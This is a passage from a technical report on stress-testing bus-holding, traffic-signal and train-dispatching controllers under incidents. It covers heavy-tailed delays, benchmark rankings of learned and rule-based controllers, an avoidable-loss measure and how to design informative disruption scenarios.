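| Distribution | Mean delay (min) | Over 60 min late | Over 120 min late |
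|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 7.5 | 0.80% | 0.14% |
| Oxford | 7.8 | 0.11% | 0.0007% |
| Normal, matched to Reading | 7.5 | 0.003% | About 3 in 10¹⁸ |

At Reading, delays of over an hour are nearly 300 times as common as the matched normal distribution implies. That distribution also implies that 28 percent of the delayed trains leave early. Oxford's average delay is slightly longer than Reading's, but its trains are one-seventh as likely to be over an hour late, so the average is a poor guide to how often long delays occur. When Briggs and Beck fit one curve to all the stations together, q is 1.355, which implies an infinite variance. In that case, delays have no finite standard deviation for a simulator to match, and a sample's standard deviation depends heavily on its longest delay.

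Briggs and Beck suggest that delays follow an exponential distribution at any one time, but that its rate drifts with conditions such as weather, holidays and track faults. Pooling good and bad periods then produces the long tail. They choose the form of the drift because it leads to their curve, and do not test it against day-by-day records. If this explanation is right, heavy tails and correlated delays are closely connected, because a bad day lengthens the delays of many trains at once.

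Long delays can also come from the way trains interact. Rondini, Berselli and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of power laws in hierarchical dynamics on multi-level graphs*, simulate trains on a grid with the same kind of random travel times throughout. When all trains have equal priority, every delay distribution is exponential. When fast trains go first, the slow trains' delays follow a power law, in which the frequency of a delay falls by a fixed factor each time its length doubles. Their fits to German records show a similar difference, with a two-hour delay about 41 times rarer than a one-hour delay for high-speed trains but only about six times rarer for local ones. They fitted the curves by least squares, which cannot reliably distinguish a power law from other heavy-tailed shapes, but the difference between the two classes is large. A simulator that delays each train separately would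 miss this source of long delays, however well it reproduced the random travel times.

These are railway figures, and bus delays need not follow the same curve, but Dong and Gayah's lognormal travel times for campus buses also have a much longer tail than a normal distribution with the same spread. On a link with the average variability of their first route, about one trip in 200 takes more than five times the mean duration, compared with fewer than one in a million under a normal distribution. The longer tail may not matter much for estimating average waits on ordinary days, but it matters a great deal if one long delay can push the route past the point where holding can recover it.

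### Readings outside the training range

Where a learned controller met few or no similar situations in training, nothing ties its output to a sensible value.

An anomaly detector for buses in Niterói, Brazil, shows how misleading the output can be, although it doesn't control anything. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records of bus trips, on the assumption that it will reconstruct abnormal trips badly. On 23 March, the day of the heaviest rain, the network's errors were so large that the researchers first concluded that a disruption had hit the whole city. The 20 most anomalous trips all came from one 90-minute window that afternoon. When the researchers removed rainfall from the inputs and retrained the network, the typical anomaly score for that window dropped from far above average to slightly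 below it, and none of its trips remained in the top 20. The buses had been running much as usual, but the network had seen too little heavy rain to reconstruct the rainfall figure.

A holding controller could fail in the same way if a blockage produced a 50-minute headway and the longest headway in training was 25 minutes. The design would still keep the hold within a fixed range, but the controller could choose a bad value within it. The even-headway rule can also produce an unhelpful hold in such a case, but an engineer can work out in advance what that hold will be.

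Large gaps can be familiar to a controller, though. One that learns by trial and error makes poor decisions at first, so its early training runs will contain severe bunching. Some designs also rescale their inputs. Dong and Gayah express each spacing as a fraction of the loop, so it always stays between 0 and 1. The danger is greatest for inputs that hardly varied in training, such as heavy rain in Niterói, and for combinations of readings that never occurred in training. The Chicago pilots guarded against such unfamiliar inputs by falling back to the even-headway rule.

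### Familiar readings with a new meaning

Such a safeguard does not help if the system has changed but the readings still look ordinary. Suppose buses are 10 minutes apart and one stops reporting its position. If the software treats the next visible bus as the follower, the bus ahead of the missing one appears to have a 10-minute gap in front and a 20-minute gap behind. The even-headway rule then holds it for five minutes, half the difference, which makes the actual spacing uneven. A 20-minute headway is not unusual on a bunched route, so no check on the range of the inputs would catch the error.

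When a bus breaks down, the controller's target headway may no longer be achievable. Xuan and colleagues calculate that losing one of N buses on a loop raises the best achievable headway from H to about N × H/(N − 1). If five buses run 6 minutes apart, the first breakdown raises it to 7.5 minutes and a second raises it to 10. After the second breakdown, Daganzo's rule, still set to 6 minutes and using the earlier values, would not hold any bus until some headway fell below 8.5 minutes. A headway could therefore shrink by 1.5 minutes before the rule responded.

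Xuan and colleagues handle this by changing the schedule. Their controller follows a virtual schedule, a set of target times that passengers never see. After a breakdown, they recompute it for the remaining buses. When one bus is too late to catch up, they make all the target times later, by just enough that its calculated hold is no longer negative. In effect, the other buses slow down so that the late one can keep pace. They support the procedure with algebra but do not simulate a breakdown. The procedure also requires a person or another program to detect that a bus has broken down. A learned controller would have to learn both the normal policy and the emergency one in training, which it cannot do if every training run keeps the whole fleet in service.

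When a road is closed, the same gap between buses can require opposite actions. The gap behind the last bus to get through grows. Holding that bus makes sense if the next one is a few minutes away, but delays passengers needlessly if the road will stay shut all afternoon. A controller that receives only gaps and loads can't choose correctly between these actions, because its input can be the same in both cases.

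It is hard to tell from records of normal operation what will happen after such a change, because many processes run at once and their effects overlap. Büchel, Spanninger and Corman (2020), in *Empirical dynamics of railway delay propagation identified during the large-scale Rastatt disruption*, used a major 2017 disruption in Germany to observe one railway system under two sets of operating conditions with the same infrastructure and timetable. They describe this as a unique chance to separate those processes. Most operators have no comparable event in their records for the line they want to control.

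### When small tests do support larger claims

Results from small disturbances tend to scale to larger ones if, over the whole range in question, no limit comes into play, the structure of the system stays the same, and the controller's response changes smoothly. Xuan and colleagues prove such a result for their family of rules. Each rule carries a fraction of each current deviation from the virtual schedule forward to the next stop. If the sizes of these fractions add up to F, with F less than 1, and no single disturbance exceeds M seconds, then no bus ever deviates by more than M/(1 − F) seconds.

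Their simplest rule carries forward 60 percent of a bus's own deviation. If disturbances are at most 10 seconds per stop, no bus strays more than 25 seconds from its target, and if they are at most 20 seconds, the bound is 50 seconds. The result for 10 seconds therefore extends to 20 without a new test. But the proof assumes that there is always enough slack. With 30 seconds of slack and β = 0.1, the calculated hold is guaranteed not to be negative only if disturbances are at most 20 seconds. At 40 seconds the formula still gives a bound of 100 seconds, but the proof no longer guarantees that buses will stay within it.

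Xuan and colleagues set the slack at three standard deviations of the calculated hold, which is enough 99.87 percent of the time if the hold is normally distributed. Heavy-tailed delays would exhaust the slack more often.

Learned controllers seldom come with such a proof, and some respond in steps. Dong and Gayah's controller, for example, chooses between holds of 0, 20, 40 and 60 seconds. A tester can still check parts of the argument by recording how often the controller reaches its maximum hold, how often a late bus has no slack left, and how close the readings come to the edge of the training range. If these events are already frequent at the strongest noise tested, there is little reason to expect the same performance under stronger noise. If they are rare, the controller can probably handle somewhat stronger noise of the same kind, but a closed road or a bus that stops reporting data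 is a different kind of disturbance and needs its own test.

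## How controllers have performed under incidents

Operators could choose a controller from nominal tests alone if the one that did best on ordinary days were always the best after a crash. The most direct evidence on whether this holds comes from traffic signals, where researchers have run many controllers through the same simulated incidents. For bus holding, the closest equivalent is Wang and Sun's test of two anomalies, which used a single seed.

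### Rankings in the T-REX benchmark

Nguyen and colleagues built T-REX, a simulation benchmark that compares signal controllers with and without incidents. It covers an artificial grid of 16 junctions and four networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, with 3 to 21 junctions each. In runs with incidents, each simulated hour contains two blockages at random places. A blockage closes anything from one lane to the whole road and lasts about 34 minutes on average, with durations drawn from an exponential distribution.

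The benchmark includes four learned controllers. IDQN trains a separate policy for each junction, using only readings from that junction's approaches. IPPO takes the same inputs but uses a different learning algorithm. MPLight applies one policy to all junctions and bases it on pressure, the difference between the queues entering and leaving a junction. FMA2C groups junctions into regions, each with a manager policy that sets goals for the region's junctions. Among the baselines, fixed timing repeats a set cycle, max-pressure picks the phase with the highest pressure, and the greedy rule picks the phase with the most approaching vehicles.

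The table shows average travel times in seconds, first without incidents and then with them. It omits the Ingolstadt corridor because the published results for that network list the greedy rule twice and leave out IDQN.

| Controller | Grid | Cologne corridor | Cologne region | Ingolstadt region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 145 / 161 | 135 / 158 | 85 / 93 | 302 / 334 |
| Max-pressure | 160 / 182 | 129 / 190 | 92 / 108 | 551 / 551 |
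| Fixed timing | 205 / 214 | 76 / 117 | 115 / 129 | 295 / 309 |
| IDQN | 146 / 192 | 92 / 150 | 86 / 102 | 243 / 263 |
| MPLight | 160 / 187 | 111 / 179 | 99 / 107 | 285 / 307 |
| FMA2C | 216 / 234 | 88 / 127 | 98 / 109 | 253 / 282 |
| IPPO | 224 / 271 | 115 / 190 | 111 / 178 | 310 / 337 |

On the grid, IDQN and the greedy rule perform almost equally without incidents, at 145.79 and 145.41 seconds. With incidents, the greedy rule's time rises to 160.78 seconds and IDQN's to 191.92, so IDQN also performs worse than max-pressure and MPLight. In the Ingolstadt region, IDQN performs best both with and without incidents, and the ranking of the controllers stays the same.

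The controllers rank similarly with and without incidents. A rank correlation of 1 means identical orderings, and 0 means unrelated ones. For the seven controllers in the table plus one that picks phases at random, the correlation is 0.90 on the grid, 0.86 in both Cologne networks and 1 in the Ingolstadt region. In all four networks, the fastest controller without incidents is also the fastest with them.

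These figures overstate the learned controllers' performance, though. They come from the best stretch of training, which is ten consecutive episodes for IDQN and MPLight and 100 for IPPO and FMA2C. When incidents are random, the best stretch will tend to be one with mild incidents. A controller can also get worse after its best stretch. On the grid with incidents, IPPO's travel time at the end of training was nearly six times its best value. The learned controllers had also trained in the same condition used to score them, so the table does not show how a controller performs in its first incident.

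### Controllers that had never met an incident

For a zero-shot test, Nguyen and colleagues trained IDQN, MPLight and FMA2C without incidents, stopped the learning, and ran 100 test episodes in each condition. On the grid, the learned controller IDQN had a shorter average travel time than max-pressure without incidents (152 versus 161 seconds) but a longer one with them (235 versus 194 seconds).

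IDQN also falls behind max-pressure under incidents in the Cologne region, where IDQN goes from 86 to 153 seconds and max-pressure from 100 to 133, and in the Ingolstadt corridor, where IDQN goes from 73 to 185 seconds and max-pressure from 81 to 137. IDQN stays ahead in the Cologne corridor. The Ingolstadt region can't be compared this way because its published figures without incidents duplicate the Ingolstadt corridor's. MPLight and FMA2C don't switch rank with max-pressure in any of these four networks, so the reversals may have more to do with IDQN's design than with learning in general.

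IDQN's results also vary far more between episodes, with a standard deviation of 90 seconds on the grid with incidents, compared with 20 seconds for max-pressure. If the episodes are independent, the 41-second difference between the averages is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the Cologne region, the difference is about one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

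Some of the performance loss in these tests has causes other than the incidents. In the Cologne region, FMA2C averaged 99 seconds at the end of training, 158 when tested without incidents and 292 when tested with them. Nguyen and colleagues measure degradation from the training result, so their index for the incident test includes the 59-second increase that occurred without incidents.

In a further experiment, trained controllers kept learning after being moved into the incident condition. On the grid, IDQN's travel time jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, then recovered gradually with large swings. Travel times for MPLight and FMA2C rose by only about 60 and 25 seconds at first, but got worse as training continued. In the Ingolstadt region, FMA2C kept improving and settled at about 303 seconds, below the greedy rule's 334. Each further episode simulates another hour with two incidents,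 so a gradual recovery would come far too late to help during a single crash.

### How the ranking changes with the incident

Averages over random incidents do not show the point at which a controller starts to fail. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) tested every controller in the same five scenarios on the grid, E1 to E5, with five trials of each. Roads on the grid have three lanes in each direction. The table lists the scenarios by their longest blockage and gives average travel times in seconds.

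| Scenario | Blockages within the hour | IDQN | MPLight | Max-pressure | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | None | 146.5 | 159.9 | 161.2 | 290.2 |
| E5 | All lanes for 10 min; all lanes for 5 min | 155.5 | 166.2 | 170.4 | 295.2 |
| E4 | Two lanes for 14 min; one lane for 9 min | 149.0 | 160.6 | 163.4 | 291.5 |
| E1 | One lane for 19 min; one lane for 5 min | 152.4 | 160.7 | 162.1 | 292.0 |
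| E2 | One lane for 29 min; one lane for 7 min | 219.5 | 162.2 | 163.1 | 291.9 |
| E3 | Two lanes for 54 min; all lanes for 41 min | 572.5 | 233.4 | 282.1 | 348.9 |

This IDQN controller was trained without incidents. It is the fastest in the table without incidents and in three of the five scenarios, but it falls behind MPLight and max-pressure in E2 and comes last in E3, far behind a fixed cycle that ignores traffic. The full comparison adds IPPO, FMA2C and CoSLight, a newer learned controller. Across all seven controllers, the rank correlation between the incident-free order and the order in each scenario is 1 in E1 and E4, 0.96 in E5, 0.36 in E2 and −0.21 in E3. A test without incidents therefore predicts the ranking almost perfectly in three scenarios but fails to predict it in E3, the most severe.

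Blockage duration explains IDQN's failures better than the number of blocked lanes. IDQN keeps its lead when the longest blockage lasts up to 19 minutes and loses it at 29, yet it handles two complete closures in E5 and fails with two single-lane blockages in E2. Five scenarios are too few to establish a threshold, and they also differ in location and start time. Long blockages are common, however, with 43 percent of incidents lasting more than 29 minutes under the simulator's distribution of durations.

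In E2 the outcome also depends heavily on chance. All five trials used the same incidents and demand, yet IDQN's average travel time for vehicles whose routes passed an incident had a standard deviation of 44 seconds across trials, compared with about 1 second for max-pressure. Bus gaps near the critical size are similarly sensitive.

IDQN may have collapsed because its policy for each junction receives no readings from the roads leading out, so it can keep sending vehicles towards a road that is already full. Max-pressure and MPLight are less likely to do this because pressure falls when the exit is congested. The simulator's records are consistent with gridlock under IDQN. The simulator normally removes a vehicle from a jam after it has stood still for five minutes, unless it is queuing behind an incident. In E3, these removals, together with any after collisions, averaged 117 per run under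 IDQN, 42 under max-pressure, 7 under MPLight and none under fixed timing. Without them, IDQN's result would probably have been worse.

A controller that loses little performance during an incident can still be a poor choice. In E3, fixed timing lost only 59 seconds compared with a clear road, the smallest loss of any controller, but it was still the second slowest, ahead of only IDQN.

### A learned controller that stayed ahead

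GNN-MPC, the controller that Nguyen and colleagues propose in the follow-up study, has the lowest average travel time on the grid without incidents (138.8 seconds) and in all five scenarios (207.8 seconds in E3). It replans every 10 seconds instead of learning a fixed rule for choosing phases. Each time, it uses a neural network to predict how queues across the grid would develop under alternative sequences of phases, then applies the first step of the best sequence it finds.

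GNN-MPC also has an information advantage, because it receives the location and the number of blocked lanes as soon as an incident starts, but this seems to matter little. Without that information, its travel time rose by 2.1 seconds on the grid, where some of its other inputs still reflected the blockage, and did not measurably change in the Ingolstadt region. GNN-MPC keeps its lead even though it predicts queues near incidents badly, so a controller can evidently make good decisions without predicting every part of the network well. When it predicts the number of queuing vehicles per lane on the grid one step ahead, its average error is 0.025 in normal traffic and 0.262 on lanes affected by incidents. Assuming that the queue will not change gives an error of 0.096 on those lanes.

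The result is based on one trained model per method, and GNN-MPC's lead is less certain when two of three lanes stay blocked for most of the hour. In that test, it beat MPLight in four of five trials, by an average of about 10 seconds.

Simulation details can also change how controllers rank. In the Ingolstadt region with incidents, max-pressure is the slowest of eight controllers in T-REX, at 551 seconds, but the third fastest of eight in the follow-up, at 310 seconds. One difference is that T-REX does not remove stuck vehicles, so a jam can last until the end of the run. The studies also differ in other ways, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values across them.

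### Does it help to train on incidents?

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, found that including incidents in training improved a controller's performance under them at a single four-way junction. Their incident occupied 50 metres of the left-most lanes on one approach for the middle two hours of a four-hour run. With a controller trained in normal traffic, the incident almost tripled travel times in extreme cases. With a controller trained on the incident, travel times averaged 250 seconds, compared with 322 for actuated signals, which adjust their green times using detectors, and 395 for fixed timing.

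In T-REX, training with incidents lowered the average travel time under incidents in only 7 of 15 combinations of controller and network. FMA2C improved in four of the five networks, IDQN in two and MPLight in one. The table compares these results with those of the 2026 follow-up for the two networks both studies cover. Each cell gives two average travel times in seconds, the first after training without incidents and the second after training with them.

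| Controller | Grid, T-REX | Grid, follow-up | Ingolstadt region, T-REX | Ingolstadt region, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | 235 / 239 | 204 / 397 | 285 / 453 | 451 / 315 |
| MPLight | 192 / 179 | 173 / 169 | 515 / 556 | 336 / 366 |
| FMA2C | 269 / 252 | 222 / 231 | 366 / 334 | 348 / 318 |

The two studies agree on whether incident training helps or hurts in four of the six cases. In both, it helps MPLight on the grid and hurts it in the Ingolstadt region. For IDQN in the Ingolstadt region, however, incident training did much worse in T-REX and much better in the follow-up. The follow-up trained one policy per method and condition, and T-REX tested a single selected policy for each, so much of the apparent effect of incident training could be due to chance differences between training runs.

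The most important difference between the single-junction study and T-REX is that Rodrigues and Azevedo trained and tested their controller on the same incident, so it could learn how to handle that particular blockage. In T-REX, every episode has a new combination of place, duration and blocked lanes, and the test uses further new ones. The single-junction controller's readings also covered the blocked approach directly, whereas in a network, a blockage several junctions away may appear in a controller's readings only as an ordinary-looking queue.

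Limited exposure to incidents may be part of the problem. In the follow-up, IDQN and MPLight trained for 100 episodes on the grid, with 200 incidents spread over 48 stretches of road, or about four per stretch. Only one in three incidents closed the road completely. But more episodes alone are not enough, since IPPO trained for 1,400 and incident training still raised its average from 182 to 709 seconds.

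IPPO's result suggests unstable learning. A random closure can lower the reward after a good decision as easily as after a bad one, which makes it harder to learn from rewards which decisions helped. Nguyen and colleagues report that, on the grid, IDQN and IPPO got worse during training with incidents but improved steadily during training without them. In the T-REX study, they suggest that controllers overfit to the incidents they encounter, and conclude that exposure does not help unless a controller has explicit information about incidents. Withholding that information from GNN-MPC had only a small effect, which counts against that conclusion, although a controller that plans ahead may need the information less than one that reacts to current readings.

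Anyone who adds incidents to training should therefore train with several random seeds and test each resulting controller on incidents not used in training.

### Demand surges and missing readings

The ranking of simple rules can also change as demand rises. Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, trained controllers on small artificial networks, then tested them on a new one with normal and doubled demand. Travel times with their greedy rule were 43 percent shorter than with fixed timing under normal demand, but 9 percent longer under doubled demand. The rule switches to the next phase whenever stopped vehicles on the approaches outnumber moving ones. In heavy traffic that condition may hold almost all the time, so the signals would keep changing without clearing any queue.

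Three learned controllers that represent the road network as a graph stayed 56 to 64 percent below fixed timing at both levels of demand. A fourth, which treats each junction separately, was slightly slower than fixed timing at both. In this test, the results at normal demand were enough to pick out the better learned controllers but put the two rules in the wrong order.

At the single junction, Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated the end of a large event by multiplying traffic from one direction by 2.5 for two hours. Even after training on this surge, the learned controller had only a 4 percent advantage over actuated signals, compared with 33 percent in normal traffic.

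In another test, detectors failed at random, so that about a sixth of the readings were missing at any time and a failed detector reported an empty lane. When a failure removed all the readings for a phase, the learned controller averaged 355 seconds, or 437 if each failure lasted ten times as long. Fixed timing, which needs no detectors, took 341. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the neural network during training, cut the learned controller's average to 286 seconds with the shorter failures and 281 with the longer ones. All the learned controllers had trained with detector failures, but those without dropout were still slower than fixed timing.

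### Ordinary junctions can also change the ranking

A learned controller's performance at one junction may not carry over to others, even without an incident. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared six signal controllers at 164 junctions modelled on Salt Lake City. On a junction from the standard benchmark, the learned controller IPPO produced 16 percent less delay than an untuned fixed-time controller, but across the 164 junctions it produced 70 percent more. Max-pressure and a tuned fixed-time controller both beat all four learned methods.

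Each junction had its own model, trained and tested there, so no model had to cope with an unfamiliar layout. Even so, the training method worked well at some junctions and badly at others. If a ranking of methods changes this much between ordinary junctions, a ranking that reverses under incidents on one network could be due to the network as much as the incidents. For example, the same methods behave very differently on the grid and in the Ingolstadt region.

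### Rare headways on a bus route

In *Disentangling aleatoric and epistemic risks in bus fleet control*, Zhang and Zheng (2026) studied a possible cause of failure in bus holding, but did not simulate an incident. Many learned controllers estimate the total future reward of each possible hold, and training steers them towards holds with high estimates. Zhang and Zheng compared these estimates with the rewards that followed on a simulated 22-stop route, grouping the results by how unusual the headways in front of and behind the bus were for that stop and direction.

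Two standard algorithms made larger errors on rarer headways, which supports the concern about readings far from those common in training. But all the rare headways came from ordinary random variation in demand and speed. A closed road would produce headways outside the range tested.

The evidence for Zhang and Zheng's own method, RE-SAC, is weaker. It trains a group of estimators, ten by default, and penalises holds on which they disagree. According to the abstract, RE-SAC reduces the error by up to 62 percent in rare states compared with soft actor-critic. However, that figure comes from average errors across all states, 1,647 for RE-SAC and 4,343 for soft actor-critic. The comparison also uses whichever RE-SAC estimator was closest to the true reward in each case, which a working controller could not do. Choosing the best of ten independent guesses in hindsight would cut the average error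 by about 85 percent even if no single guess were better than soft actor-critic's. The estimators are not independent, so the effect here is smaller, but it could account for much of the reported reduction.

RE-SAC earned a better total reward than soft actor-critic in ordinary simulation, about −400,000 against −550,000. When Zhang and Zheng kept the penalty for disagreement but removed a separate safeguard against random noise, the reward fell to −1.2 million. A measure intended to make a controller cautious in unfamiliar situations can therefore severely worsen its performance in familiar ones. The effect of estimation errors on decisions also needs to be tested separately, because an error that raises the estimates for every possible hold equally doesn't change their ranking.

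### How far the signal results apply to buses and trains

The signal experiments show that a controller can rank first in nominal tests and last in a severe incident. The same could happen to bus and train controllers, which have similar gaps in their training and inputs. The experiments do not show how often this would happen, or how long a blockage would have to last to cause it.

Failures spread differently under signal control than under bus holding. A signal controller that sends vehicles into a full road can block the junction in every direction, and it makes a new decision every 10 seconds, or 180 per junction during a half-hour blockage. On a route with a bus every 10 minutes, a holding controller makes about three decisions per stop in that time, and a cap limits each hold. Poor holding can still lengthen waits badly, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but it is unlikely to cause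 the kind of gridlock that seems to have built up under IDQN.

Train dispatching resembles signal control more closely, because trains compete for the same track and a bad sequence of decisions can leave them deadlocked. A dispatcher that considers only nearby trains could fail as IDQN did, by admitting a train to a section that the train cannot leave. But trains follow planned paths and have fewer alternative routes than cars, so travel times from a road grid can't be used to estimate train delays.

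The signal results apply most directly to buses that share the affected roads. In E3, vehicles whose planned routes passed an incident averaged 614 seconds under IDQN and 382 under MPLight. Unlike a motorist, a bus driver in such a queue could not simply take another road.

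## Choosing disruption scenarios that are informative

In three of the five incident scenarios on the signal grid, the blockages were short and the controllers ranked almost exactly as they did on a clear road. IDQN's performance collapsed only in the two scenarios with longer blockages. Adding incidents to a test is therefore not enough, because many incidents provide no new information about the controllers.

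A disruption scenario is informative if it meets five conditions:

- It could happen on the route in question.
- Some policy can do better in it than failure.
- Controllers, or a controller and a baseline, get different results in it.
- The loss matters to passengers or the operator.
- It is not a copy of something the controller met in training.

### Plausible, but not hopeless

Bank supervisors require stress scenarios to be plausible, severe, and suggestive of actions that reduce risk. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) defines these requirements precisely and searches a set of plausible events for the one with the largest loss. In transit testing, this search would often select events in which no controller can help, since those tend to produce the largest losses. To compare controllers, testers should look for the largest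 loss that a better decision could have prevented.

Most studies that search for critical scenarios in automated driving do not consider whether the failure was avoidable, according to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions in a driving simulator, counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before impact, the car had 5 metres of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. In one set-up, only about 40 percent of the collisions met this fairly loose criterion. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) suggests giving unavoidable collisions lower priority.

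*Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) creates scenarios in which the collision is avoidable. It works backward from the moment of a collision until the car has at least one safe path, and starts the scenario there. The same procedure works for a bus route. If a 40-minute gap has opened and it is too late to hold any bus ahead of it, the tester moves the start of the run back until some sequence of holds would have kept the gap smaller. The new start time also shows how early the controller had to act.

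Whether a failure counts as avoidable also depends on who the controller is compared with. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) compares automated vehicles with a skilled and attentive human driver. The transit equivalent would be an experienced dispatcher. The comparison can cover a whole category of scenarios or one scenario at a time. A vehicle can match the human across a category but still crash in cases the human would handle, because it does better in others. Similarly, a controller's average performance over all blockages can hide a failure at one stop.

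### Avoidable loss

Let L(c, s) be the loss of controller c in scenario s, for example the average wait in minutes. Let L*(s) be the lowest loss that any known policy achieves in that scenario under the same operating limits. Then:

avoidable loss A(c, s) = L(c, s) − L*(s)

The table gives illustrative average waits, in minutes, on a route with a bus every 10 minutes. The tester counts an average above 12 minutes as a failure.

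| Scenario | No control | Even-headway rule | Learned controller | Best known | Learned controller's avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bus runs 2 minutes late | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| No bus can leave the garage for the first hour | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| A crash closes the road for 30 minutes | 15.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 2.7 |

Only the crash scenario separates the controllers, because the simple rule stays within the failure limit and the learned controller exceeds it. Every policy passes when one bus is late, and none can pass when the garage is shut. The learned controller's avoidable loss is zero in both of those cases, so the tester also needs the failure limit to tell these two cases apart.

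The best known result for the crash depends on what the operator allows. If the road closes just as a bus arrives, people at stops beyond the crash see headways of 10, 10 and 40 minutes. Their average wait is the sum of the squared headways divided by twice the total, or 1,800/120 = 15 minutes. If the two buses already past the crash waited 10 and 20 minutes, all three headways would be 20 minutes and the average wait would be 10. But van der Werff, van Oort and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Control for Regulating Frequent Bus Service*, note that passengers and drivers on frequent services generally find holds of more than a minute unacceptable. One-minute holds at ten stops add up to 10 minutes, which is enough for headways of 15, 15 and 30 minutes and an average wait of 11.3. The reference should therefore obey the same cap as the controller. (A full calculation would also count the riders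 delayed on the held buses and the extra boarding time.)

L* is only the best known result, so avoidable loss can be too low or too high. It is too low if nobody has tried a good policy, and a scenario that looks hopeless may have a solution. If the reference comes from an optimiser that is given the road's reopening time in advance, avoidable loss is too high for any controller without that information. On the signal grid, IDQN's avoidable loss in the most severe scenario was about 365 seconds, measured against GNN-MPC, which had the blockage's location.

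It can help to calculate a second reference that allows more actions, such as turning buses back before they reach the crash. If a holding controller is close to the best holding policy but far from the best policy of any kind, more training will not help much, and the operator needs actions other than holding.

### Records, and scenarios generated from them

Incident logs record when and where incidents happened, and vehicle-location records show how they affected the buses. Van der Werff and colleagues used location records and the operator's advice to choose two scenarios for line 400 between Leiden and Zoetermeer in the Netherlands. The route is 14 km long and has 10 to 12 buses an hour. One scenario was a real detour from March 2016, which made a section of the route take 1.5 times as long southbound and 3 times as long northbound. The other was a bridge opening that blocked the road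 for 4 minutes.

Van der Werff and colleagues compared holding buses to the timetable with holding them to even headways, using no learned controllers. In normal operation the two approaches performed almost equally, with passengers gaining at most 20 seconds, or about 1 percent of the travel time they experienced. During a detour, headway control saved 5 to 20 percent. After a bridge opening, headway control restored regular spacing, while timetable control left two buses running as a pair.

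The controllers nearly tied because the timetable contained so much spare time that buses often reached the holding points early, and holding an early bus until its scheduled departure also evens out the headways. The detour used up that spare time, and timetable control does not hold a bus that is already late. The scenario was informative because it removed something that one of the controllers depended on. It may overstate the advantage of headway control a little, though, because a detour that lasts three weeks gives an operator time to issue a new timetable.

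Records are a limited source of scenarios because they contain only disruptions that have already happened, and they combine the effects of each disruption with the effects of the response. For example, a blockage will look mild in the location data if a dispatcher quickly found a spare bus.

A generative model can produce events that are not in the historical record. In *Data-Driven Stress Testing of Intermodal Freight Networks Using GAN-Generated Disruption Scenarios*, Wang, Camur and colleagues (2026) trained one on storm records from the Tennessee Valley in the United States, then used an optimisation model to reroute ten shipments around each generated disruption. Without disruption, the shipments cost $4.92 million.

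| Scenario | Source | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee River flood | Generated | +27% |
| Lower Mississippi storm | Generated | +0.3% |
| Ohio River navigation restriction | Generated | None measurable |
| Mississippi flood, 2023 | Historical | +3.5% |
| Tornado outbreak, 2024 | Historical | +0.5% |
| Mississippi low water, 2023 | Historical | None |

An event that sounds serious can evidently leave the system unaffected, either because the network has spare routes or because the modelled shipments never needed the closed route. Such a scenario is useful for finding redundancy, but it cannot show which of two controllers handles disruption better.

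The optimiser replans with full knowledge of what will close and when. Each figure, including the 27 percent, therefore estimates L*(s), the part of the loss that good decisions cannot remove, and does not measure a controller's failure. To test a dispatcher or a learned controller, someone would have to run it through the same flood and measure how much greater the loss is.

Wang and colleagues attribute the large losses to failures at several places at once, but their figures suggest that a single place matters at least as much. Closing the Port of Knoxville alone adds $1,016,169, about three-quarters of the increase in the Tennessee River flood and exactly the increase reported for a disruption across North Alabama. Anyone who builds a compound scenario should also run its parts separately.

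### Asking dispatchers, and working backwards

Dispatchers know about events that logs don't record, such as a delivery lorry that blocks the same stop most Fridays. A hazard analysis looks for scenarios more systematically. The tester lists everything the controller relies on (the road, the vehicles, the drivers, the location feed, the passenger counts) and asks what would happen if each were missing, late or wrong. Asking what could be wrong often reveals scenarios that nobody has simulated, such as a location feed that keeps repeating a bus's last position. Dispatchers can also review results. Van der Werff and colleagues' procedure includes showing the simulations to drivers, managers and planners to catch factors the model omits, such as crew availability.

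Reverse stress testing starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to its causes. In ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), each of the 110 banks had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would lower its main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. Their scenarios varied widely and included military conflicts, broken supply chains and cyberattacks.

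For a bus route, the starting point might be a 40-minute gap on a 10-minute service. At least three sequences of events can produce it. A crash can close the road for 30 minutes just as a bus arrives, or the garage can cancel three trips in a row. The gap can also grow from an ordinary two-minute delay. If each extra minute of headway adds 6 seconds of boarding, as in the earlier example, and nobody corrects the delay, it reaches 30 minutes after 29 stops, provided the bus has room for everyone. In this third case the controller has stopped working, perhaps because its data feed failed. A tester who began with a list of road incidents would probably miss it, because nothing has happened on the road.

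Two of the supervisors' findings also apply to transit. First, some banks needed larger shocks than others to reach the target. ECB Banking Supervision notes that if a bank's scenario has to go beyond what is statistically plausible, the bank may have a low risk profile, or its model may not respond enough to the scenario. Likewise, if a simulated route develops a 40-minute gap only after a three-hour closure, the tester should check the simulator before crediting the controller with the result. Second, many banks planned similar rescue measures, which may work less well if everyone takes them at once. Bus routes would have the same problem if their recovery plans all relied on the same spare vehicles.

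### What a scenario has to specify

"A crash on the route" leaves too much open for another team to repeat the test. A full specification fixes eight things:

| Parameter | Example for a blockage |
|---|---|
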